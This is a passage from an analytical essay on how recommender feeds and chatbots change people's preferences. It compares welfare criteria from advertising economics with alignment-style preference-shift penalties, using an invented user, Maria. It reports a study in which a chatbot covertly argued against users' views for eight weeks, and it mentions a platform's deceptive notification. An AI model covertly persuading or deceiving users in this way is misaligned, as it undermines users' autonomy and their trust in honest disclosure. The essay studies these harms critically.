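People often worry more about a steady push that they don't notice than about any single post. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested such a push with a chatbot instead of a feed. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without telling them that it was trying to persuade them. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

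Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (about 1 percentage point), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36 (21 points). Hiding the persuasion and spreading it over weeks therefore didn't make it powerful here. If anything, people seem to change their minds more when given a direct argument.

The comparison with feeds is imperfect because users had to raise the subject with the chatbot, and people may not often discuss economic policy with one. A feed can show posts on a subject several times a day without the user raising it. The effect of X's algorithm on views about policy and current events was over three times as large as the chatbot's in standard deviations, although participants in the two studies were asked about different things.

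If manipulation means covert influence, then the manipulative chatbot in this experiment was the hidden one, which had a much smaller effect than the open conversation. A regulator who looked only for large changes in opinion would investigate the open conversation instead of the hidden chatbot.

### Small effects over many years

Most people have used their feeds for far longer than seven weeks. Whether a small effect grows with time depends on how much of it lasts. Suppose each month of use moves Maria's opinion by an amount $m$, and a share $k$ of the total shift survives from one month to the next. In the long run, the shift approaches

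$$m\,(1 + k + k^2 + \dots) = \frac{m}{1-k}$$

Let $m$ be half a point on a 100-point scale. The table shows the total shift with two different values of $k$.

| | After 1 month | After 6 months | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% survives each month | 0.5 points | 0.8 points | 0.8 points |
| 95% survives each month | 0.5 points | 2.6 points | 10 points |

A one-month experiment would produce the same result in both cases, although the long-run effect is twelve times as large in one as in the other. Researchers therefore need to measure persistence both to tell whether a feed changed people's minds or only their moods, and to estimate the effect of a lifetime of use from a short experiment.

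Research on persuasion by chatbots provides some evidence about $k$. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), people in Britain discussed a political issue with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them, and between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. If the effects of feeds fade as fast, years of use would add little to the effect of the first few months. But feeds may be different, because people repeatedly see similar posts and start to follow the accounts that publish them. Stray and colleagues suspect that the effects they measured had levelled off, since industry experience suggests that users adjust to a new ranking within about three months. That experience is mostly about how people use a platform, and their opinions may take longer to settle.

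The simple formula also assumes the monthly push is constant. It could weaken as Maria's views approach those in her feed, or strengthen as the algorithm learns which posts hold her attention.

### Teenagers

The participants in the political experiments were adults, and those in Gauthier and colleagues' study were about 50 years old on average. Most people that age have had decades to form their political loyalties and taste in music, and it would be surprising if seven weeks on X undid them. A 13-year-old may not yet have a party or a favourite kind of music, so a feed might help form these preferences.

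Experiments on teenagers would be harder to run. Researchers would need parents' consent, and randomly assigning some teenagers a feed that the researchers suspected was harmful would raise ethical problems. Assigning some of them a less personalized feed would be easier to justify. The study would also have to last for years, since the question is what kind of adults they become. Researchers would have to compare the two groups at the end, because a preference that didn't exist at the start has no baseline from which to measure change.

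### When everyone's feed changes

An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people can't capture everything that would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed. Journalists, politicians and entertainers would start making whatever the new ranking rewarded, and users would pass on what they saw to their friends. Stray and colleagues could not measure either effect. They expect both to increase the benefit of their rankings, since people who are less hostile share less hostile posts. They also point out that their extension worked only on desktop computers, while people mostly use social media on their phones.

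The same problem makes it hard to measure the harm that existing feeds have done. Suppose engagement ranking has made politicians ruder, and everyone now thinks worse of their political opponents as a result. People who switch to a chronological feed for an experiment still follow those politicians, hear them on the radio and argue about them with relatives. Both groups in the experiment live with the ruder politicians, so comparing the groups doesn't reveal this part of the harm.

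An algorithm's learning can also affect the comparison group. Luo and colleagues note that the platform trained its system on data from all users together, so the responses of people who saw the sleep reminders may have slightly altered the feeds of people who didn't. They therefore regard their estimates as lower bounds. To measure effects on a whole population, a company could change the feed in some cities or countries and not in others, though people in different places also influence each other.

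### Tests that platforms don't publish

Platforms are best placed to fill these gaps because they can assign millions of people to different rankings, on phones as well as computers, and follow them for years. Gauthier and colleagues, working outside the platform, relied mostly on participants' reports that they had stayed on the assigned feed, and had too few participants to compare small groups reliably. They also warn that a platform can change its algorithm during a study without telling the researchers. Piccardi and colleagues say that experiments on feed algorithms are becoming harder to carry out.

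The sleep-reminder experiment suggests that companies may know more than they publish. The platform ran it in 2022, and the public account from 2026 omits the size of the boost and some of the usage figures, which the company keeps confidential. A platform that runs many such tests can choose which results to publish, so the published ones may not be typical. Platforms also tend to record what they can sell, which may not include whether users' preferences have changed. In this experiment, the platform tracked viewing in 38 categories for two months. A short survey of the same 200,000 people would have shown whether any of them had come to like different things.

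## Where the welfare criteria and the shift penalties disagree

If a platform surveyed its users and found that Maria's tastes had changed, economists and alignment researchers could accept the results and still disagree about whether the feed had harmed her.

### One user, three sets of tastes

In this invented example, which leaves out temptation for now, Maria values a clip at 1 and a documentary at 2 when she joins. After months on a feed that promotes clips, she values a clip at 3 and a documentary at 1. On a random feed, she would have come to value them at 1.5 and 2. The feed that promotes clips now shows her ten of them.

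| | Ten clips | Ten documentaries |
|---|---|---|
| Current tastes | 30 | 10 |
| Initial tastes | 10 | 20 |
| Random-feed tastes | 15 | 20 |

The distance formula that Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022 compares the clips' current value to her with their value under a baseline. The shift is 30 − 10 = 20 measured from her initial tastes and 30 − 15 = 15 measured from the random-feed baseline.

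| Position | Verdict on the clip feed | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement ranking | Success, since 30 is more than 10 | Her current tastes |
| Rational addiction | No harm if she foresaw the change | What she knew when she started |
| Long-run criterion | No harm now, since she plans to watch clips and does | When she makes the plan |
| Consistent choices | No verdict, since she chose documentaries in January and clips in June | Whether either choice was a mistake |
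| Shift penalty, initial tastes | A shift of 20 | Whether her first tastes deserve trust |
| Shift penalty, random feed | A shift of 15 | Whether a random feed deserves trust |
| Unambiguous desirability | Fails against a random feed, passes against no feed | What "doing nothing" means |
| Manipulation as a method | No verdict | How the feed changed her tastes |

Economists of the Chicago school could call the change in Maria's tastes an investment. Each early clip gave her at most 1 unit less than the documentary she could have watched instead. Each clip now gives her 3 units, whereas a documentary would have given her 2 if her tastes had stayed the same. If she needed 200 clips to acquire the taste, the next 200 make up for what she lost.

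Unambiguous desirability requires the feed to be at least as good as doing nothing by every set of tastes she could have. If doing nothing means showing her a random feed of five clips and five documentaries, the clip feed fails, because it is worth 10 by her initial tastes and the random feed would be worth 15. If doing nothing means having no feed, and she would get nothing from the spare time, the clip feed passes by all three sets of tastes.

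A shift penalty also gives different results depending on when designers introduce it. The 2022 objective adds up the three values in the first table, so ten clips score 30 + 10 + 15 = 55. If the system had served documentaries from the start and left her tastes unchanged, ten of them would have scored 20 + 20 + 20 = 60, so a system penalized from the start would have chosen documentaries. Now that her tastes have changed, documentaries score only 10 + 20 + 20 = 50, so a system that adds the penalty now keeps serving clips. If the designers also treat her tastes on the day they add the penalty as her "initial" ones, clips score 30 + 30 + 15 = 75. A platform that adopted the penalty this way would protect the tastes its old feed had produced.

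### Four changes to the case

Now suppose Maria's tastes stay fixed at 1 for a clip and 2 for a documentary, but each clip also has a pull of 1.5 that she feels only in the moment. A clip then feels worth 2.5, so she watches ten clips after planning to watch ten documentaries. By her own tastes she gets 10 instead of 20, which is a loss of 10 by the long-run criterion. A correct measure of preference shift would be zero, however strong the pull became, because her tastes haven't changed.

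A welcome new taste has the opposite result. In January, an opera aria is worth 0.5 to Maria, and she wishes she liked opera more. By June the feed has raised an aria's value to 4, while a random feed would have raised it to 1. A documentary is worth 2 throughout. Ten arias are now worth 40 to her, which is 35 more than in January and 30 more than under the random feed. Both shifts are much larger than for the clips. She is glad of the change in June and at every later date. Yet the penalized score for ten arias is 40 + 5 + 10 = 55, against 60 for ten documentaries, so a penalized system would never have introduced her to opera.

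Pettigrew's test of whether a person approves of a change before and after it happens would distinguish the taste for opera from the taste for clips, because in January she wanted to acquire only the taste for opera. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their framework can only indirectly express such wishes about being influenced.

A feed can also change someone's plans along with her tastes. Maria plans to watch clips for half an hour in January and for three hours in June, and both times she does what she planned. She wouldn't pay for a time limit or choose in advance to give up the clips, so a self-control experiment would find no problem. The shift measure would respond, because each clip is now worth 2 more to her than it was. But if she watched six times as many clips, the total distance would be six times as large, even if her tastes had changed no further. Dividing by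 the number of clips would fix this, but neither the total nor the average shows whether the three hours are good for her.

In the last variation, the model used to estimate Maria's preferences has no term for temptation. Her tastes are again fixed at 1 for clips and 2 for documentaries, and her feed offers equal numbers of each. Under the choice rule that Carroll and colleagues assume, with $\beta = 1$, she picks a clip 27% of the time. A redesign then adds the pull of 1.5 to clips, and she picks one 62% of the time. From this increase, the model estimates that a clip's value to her has risen from 1 to 2.5, a shift of 15 over ten clips, when the true shift is zero. The penalty would push the system away from clips, which would help her, but only by luck, because the penalty would be responding to a shift that didn't happen.

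If the pull had been there since she joined, the model would have assigned each clip a value of 2.5 from the beginning and detected no shift. It would rate ten clips at 25 by her initial tastes, more than ten documentaries, so the penalty would discourage changes that weaken the pull.

Carroll and colleagues found in their simulations that errors in predicting choices were a good sign that the assumed choice rule was wrong. That check would not help here, because a model in which a clip is worth 2.5 predicts the same choices as one in which it is worth 1 and has a pull of 1.5. To tell them apart, someone would have to observe what Maria chooses in advance, when she doesn't feel the pull.

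### Judging by tastes before or after

Economists faced the question of which tastes should count long before feeds existed, because advertising can change what people want. Bagwell (2003), in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, traces one answer to the economist Dorothea Braithwaite, who in the 1920s judged advertising by the tastes people had before they saw it. Dixit and Norman, in *Advertising and Welfare* (1976, published in a journal in 1978), tried using tastes from before the advertising and tastes from after it, but required the same tastes for judging both situations.

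Suppose a company with no competitors sells a subscription for $5 a month. It has 100 subscribers, and each costs $3 to serve. It spends $15 on a campaign that increases demand, so it raises the price to $5.10 and now has 105 subscribers. Its profit, after paying for the campaign, rises by $5.50. The table uses invented straight-line demand curves.

| Tastes used | Change for customers | Change in profit | Total |
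|---|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign, for both situations | −$10.75 | +$5.50 | −$5.25 |
| After the campaign, for both situations | −$9.75 | +$5.50 | −$4.25 |
| Each situation judged by the tastes of the time | +$10.25 | +$5.50 | +$15.75 |

The campaign is wasteful whether it is judged by people's tastes before the advertising or after it. The 100 existing subscribers each pay 10 cents more, which transfers $10 to the company without creating anything. The company counts that $10 as a gain when it decides whether to advertise. The choice of tastes makes little difference because it affects only the value of the five extra subscriptions. Dixit and Norman concluded that a company with this kind of market power advertises too much whenever its advertising raises the price, even judged by the tastes the advertising created.

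The last row shows the opposite result because it includes $20 for the subscribers' increased liking for something they already had. Fisher and McGowan (1979) argued that people can value advertising itself, for example because an advertised product may bring its owner prestige. Dixit and Norman (1979) replied that the real question was whether people have preferences about advertising itself or whether it only shifts their preferences about goods. They suspected that some economists would choose the first view to avoid the consequences of the second. In the 1990s, Becker and Murphy did treat advertisements as goods. In that approach people's tastes stay the same, so the question of whose tastes should count doesn't arise.

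Other replies concerned the customers. Bagwell describes an argument by Kotowitz and Mathewson that advertising may tell people about a product they would have wanted all along, and their gain surely counts. Shapiro (1980) pointed out that Dixit and Norman's analysis fails with more than one consumer, because it assumes that existing buyers will be the ones who value the product most after the campaign. If they aren't, advertising can help by getting the product to people who now value it more. This matters less for feeds, since one person watching a clip doesn't stop anyone else from watching it. Bagwell also notes that the evidence on whether advertising raises prices is mixed. If it doesn't, and the increased liking counts toward welfare, a monopolist advertises too little.

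The choice of standard can make a big difference with real data. In *Advertising and Consumer Welfare*, Alston, Chalfant and Piggott (1997) studied meat advertising in Australia and included its direct effect on consumers as well as its effect on prices. Goddard (1996), discussing an earlier version with the same title, reports that Dixit and Norman's method gave consumer losses less than a tenth as large. The difference was enough that the campaign was a benefit overall by Dixit and Norman's method but a loss when its direct effect on consumers was included.

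The fixed standards give opposite answers for Maria's feed. Replacing ten documentaries with ten clips lowers her welfare by 10 by her initial tastes and raises it by 20 by her current ones. Judging each month by that month's tastes gives a gain of 10, since the documentaries were worth 20 to her in January and the clips are worth 30 in June. A long-horizon engagement system uses this comparison, because it scores every click by the user's preferences at the time. Designers who train such a system therefore adopt Fisher and McGowan's position, probably without knowing it.

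Dixit and Norman's test can still identify some harms that exist whether we judge by a user's old tastes or new ones. Feeds are free, but adverts make them less valuable to users, as a price would. Suppose the platform takes advantage of Maria's enthusiasm for clips by adding adverts that make each clip worth 0.3 less to her. Over ten clips, she loses 3 by either set of tastes.

Alston and colleagues caution against looking at one product at a time, because people on a fixed budget who buy more of one food because of advertising must spend less on something else. Maria's evening hours are also fixed, so anyone who measures only her growing enjoyment of clips will miss what she has given up.

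### Why a random feed should count as natural

The other dispute is about what to compare Maria with. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues chose a random feed as their natural baseline because it at least removes the system's power to steer her. They described it as an approximation to having no recommender system.

A random feed is a poor approximation of having no recommender, because without one Maria would search, ask friends or go out instead of sitting through random videos. "Random" is also ambiguous, since a system could pick at random from all videos, all creators or all subjects. If years of engagement ranking have led creators to make mostly clips, a random selection of videos will be mostly clips too. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, most users drifted away from their starting preferences even with the random feed.

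The best argument for using a random feed as the baseline is that it shows what the ranking did. An experiment needs some comparison, and random selection is clear and repeatable. But the penalty also requires the baseline to be safe, which is a much stronger claim, because a random feed can be a fair comparison even if it would be bad for Maria.

Chronological order is a more familiar alternative. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (2023) proposes comparing a user's feed with a baseline of content the user has agreed to see, and gives the chronological timeline as a common choice. Maria has at least chosen the accounts she follows, but *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a chronological feed as giving each followed account attention in proportion to how much it posts. If Maria follows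 a furniture restorer who posts once a week and a gossip page that posts 20 times a day, only one post in 141 will be about furniture.

The algorithm may also have influenced whom she follows, as it did in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X. Measuring the two feeds side by side is also difficult, because engagement with one may affect the platform's model of the user's preferences. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) notes this possibility in its comparison of X's algorithmic and chronological feeds, which uses accounts that browse both.

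Comparing against no feed would include everything else Maria might do with her evenings. This is closest to what many worried people have in mind, but it measures the effect of the whole app, including her friends' messages, not just the ranking. The table shows how much the choice of comparison could matter.

| Baseline | What a clip would be worth to her | Shift over ten clips |
|---|---|---|
| Her tastes when she joined | 1 | 20 |
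| Random feed | 1.5 | 15 |
| Chronological feed, mostly from accounts that post clips | 2.5 | 5 |
| No feed, with more evenings spent among friends | 0.5 | 25 |

Researchers who study "algorithmic amplification" have the same difficulty. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* describes amplification as extra reach compared with "some other neutral baseline". Testimony from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2021) points out that sorting posts by time is itself an algorithm, and that there is often no single, simple baseline. In *Making Amplification Measurable*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) consider the term too ambiguous to use in law.

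The right baseline depends on the decision. A regulator considering a ban on autoplay should compare the feed with the same feed without autoplay. A parent deciding whether to give a child a phone should compare it with no feed. Each comparison shows what would change if the person acted, though neither baseline is inherently natural. If a baseline has to represent how Maria ought to have developed, designers need a view about what is good for her, which the penalty was supposed to let them avoid.

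### Dollars and model scores

The two kinds of measure also need different data and go wrong in different ways.

| | Self-control experiment | Shift measure |
|---|---|---|
| Data | People's plans, their use, and what they would pay for a limit | What the feed offered, what users chose, and an assumed choice rule |
| Who can collect it | Outside researchers with willing participants | Mostly the platform |
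| Result | Minutes and dollars | A score from a model |
| Harms it tends to miss | Tempting features that users don't foresee, and plans that the feed has changed | Constant temptation |
| What it may wrongly flag | Limits that people set to please the researchers | Welcome new tastes, and temptation that looks like a new taste |

A platform could estimate preference shifts without paying or contacting anyone. Carroll and colleagues used 10,000 simulated histories of ten choices each, three-quarters of them for training. A large platform has far more histories, but it also needs them to come from varied feeds, because a model can't estimate how documentaries change preferences from the records of people who never see any.

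Results are easier to use when they are measured in money. Allcott and colleagues estimated a loss of $4.62 per person over three weeks. A regulator can compare that loss with the cost of a rule or with what people gain from the app, but can't do the same with a shift of 20 because it isn't measured in money.

Model scores also have a deeper problem: when people always have to choose something, we can infer from their choices only how much more they value one item than another. Values of 3 for clips and 1 for documentaries predict the same choices as 2 and 0, or 12 and 10. But the total shift over ten clips, measured from an initial value of 1, would be 20, 10 or 110 respectively. Carroll and colleagues avoid this by representing both preferences and items as directions on a circle, so values run from −1 to 1. This is a reasonable convention, but it assumes that everyone's strongest taste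 is equally strong.

Carroll and colleagues report that their combined measure, the sum of three scores, rates the unpenalized long-horizon system 35% worse than the myopic one (6.33 versus 9.69). The ranking of the two systems means more than this percentage, which depends on where the scale starts. Adding 10 points to every score would leave the ranking unchanged but reduce the percentage to about 8%.

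Measuring welfare in dollars is convenient, but it doesn't settle whose tastes should count. If someone asks Maria in June how much she would have to be paid to give up clips, she will answer based on her June tastes, which the feed has influenced.

### An alarm and a judge

The measures tend to make different mistakes, so a platform could use a shift measure to find changes worth investigating and people's own informed choices to judge them. Carroll and colleagues propose investigating large shifts but don't provide a way to judge them, and using informed choices would add one.

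The platform would first give a new ranking to one random group of users and the old ranking to another. It would compare what the groups come to value, using surveys as well as clicks. It would also compare how far each group exceeds its own plans, because constant temptation doesn't shift preferences and the first comparison would miss it. If either difference is large, the platform would tell people what it found, for example that users of the new ranking came to prefer clips and watched for 40 minutes more each day. People would then choose a feed for the following month, starting the next day, so that they decide before they feel tempted. The platform would offer this choice both to newcomers and to people who had used the new ranking for months.

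| Informed newcomers | Experienced users | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | Keep the new ranking | Opera |
| Refuse | Refuse | Withdraw it | Clips that tempt Maria but don't change her tastes |
| Accept | Refuse | Warn newcomers and make it easy to leave | The would-be poet who hates being a poet |
| Refuse | Accept | No verdict from choices | Clips that Maria has come to love |

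This procedure would also correct the model that wrongly classified temptation as preference. The model would flag a new taste for clips, but Maria would pick documentaries if she chose in advance.

The platform should set a low threshold for flagging new rankings, because people in a choice trial can clear a harmless ranking that was flagged, but a harmful one that was missed never reaches a trial. Suppose 10 of 100 new rankings are harmful, and the platform flags 8 of them along with 27 harmless ones. It would have to run 35 choice trials to find the 8 harmful rankings. A company that already runs experiments on millions of people could run that many.

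*Constructive Alignment* also combines a limit on influence with later endorsement, but a policy has to meet both conditions. The opera feed would fail if it exceeded the limit, however glad Maria was. Because the endorsement comes only at the end, a small enough change could pass even if newcomers would have refused it.

When newcomers refuse and experienced users accept, the platform can personalize the choice, so that newcomers start with documentaries and experienced users keep their clips. This respects what each person wants now, but it doesn't settle whether the company wronged the experienced users by changing their tastes without asking. Those users are poorly placed to complain because they like the result.

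### Cases that still escape

A feed could change people's preferences too slowly to set off the alarm. Suppose a platform releases ten new rankings in a year, and each raises the value users place on a clip by 0.2. Each ranking causes a shift of only 2 over ten clips compared with the previous one, so an alarm set at 5 never goes off, even though the value of a clip rises from 1 to 3 over the year. The platform could detect the change by keeping some users on the original ranking all year and comparing them with everyone else, although those users would still see the clips that creators had started making for everyone else.

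Informed newcomers might each accept a feed only because their friends use it. Researchers could avoid this by letting a whole school class choose as a group, but they couldn't easily do the same for a country.

Children may have no earlier tastes to consult. A 13-year-old who has never used a feed may not understand what it would mean to care more about appearance, and a 16-year-old who has used one for years would judge the feed with tastes it helped to form. Parents could choose for them, but they would use their own tastes.

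People can also choose only from what the platform offers. If documentaries have disappeared because nobody was recommending them, newcomers and experienced users may both accept the clip feed as better than nothing.

The procedure would also fail to detect a trick that does no measurable damage. The false message about a waiting friend neither changed Maria's tastes nor kept her up later than she had planned. She would probably refuse more such tricks if someone told her about this one and asked, but nothing in the procedure would lead anyone to ask. The platform would need a separate rule against deceiving people.
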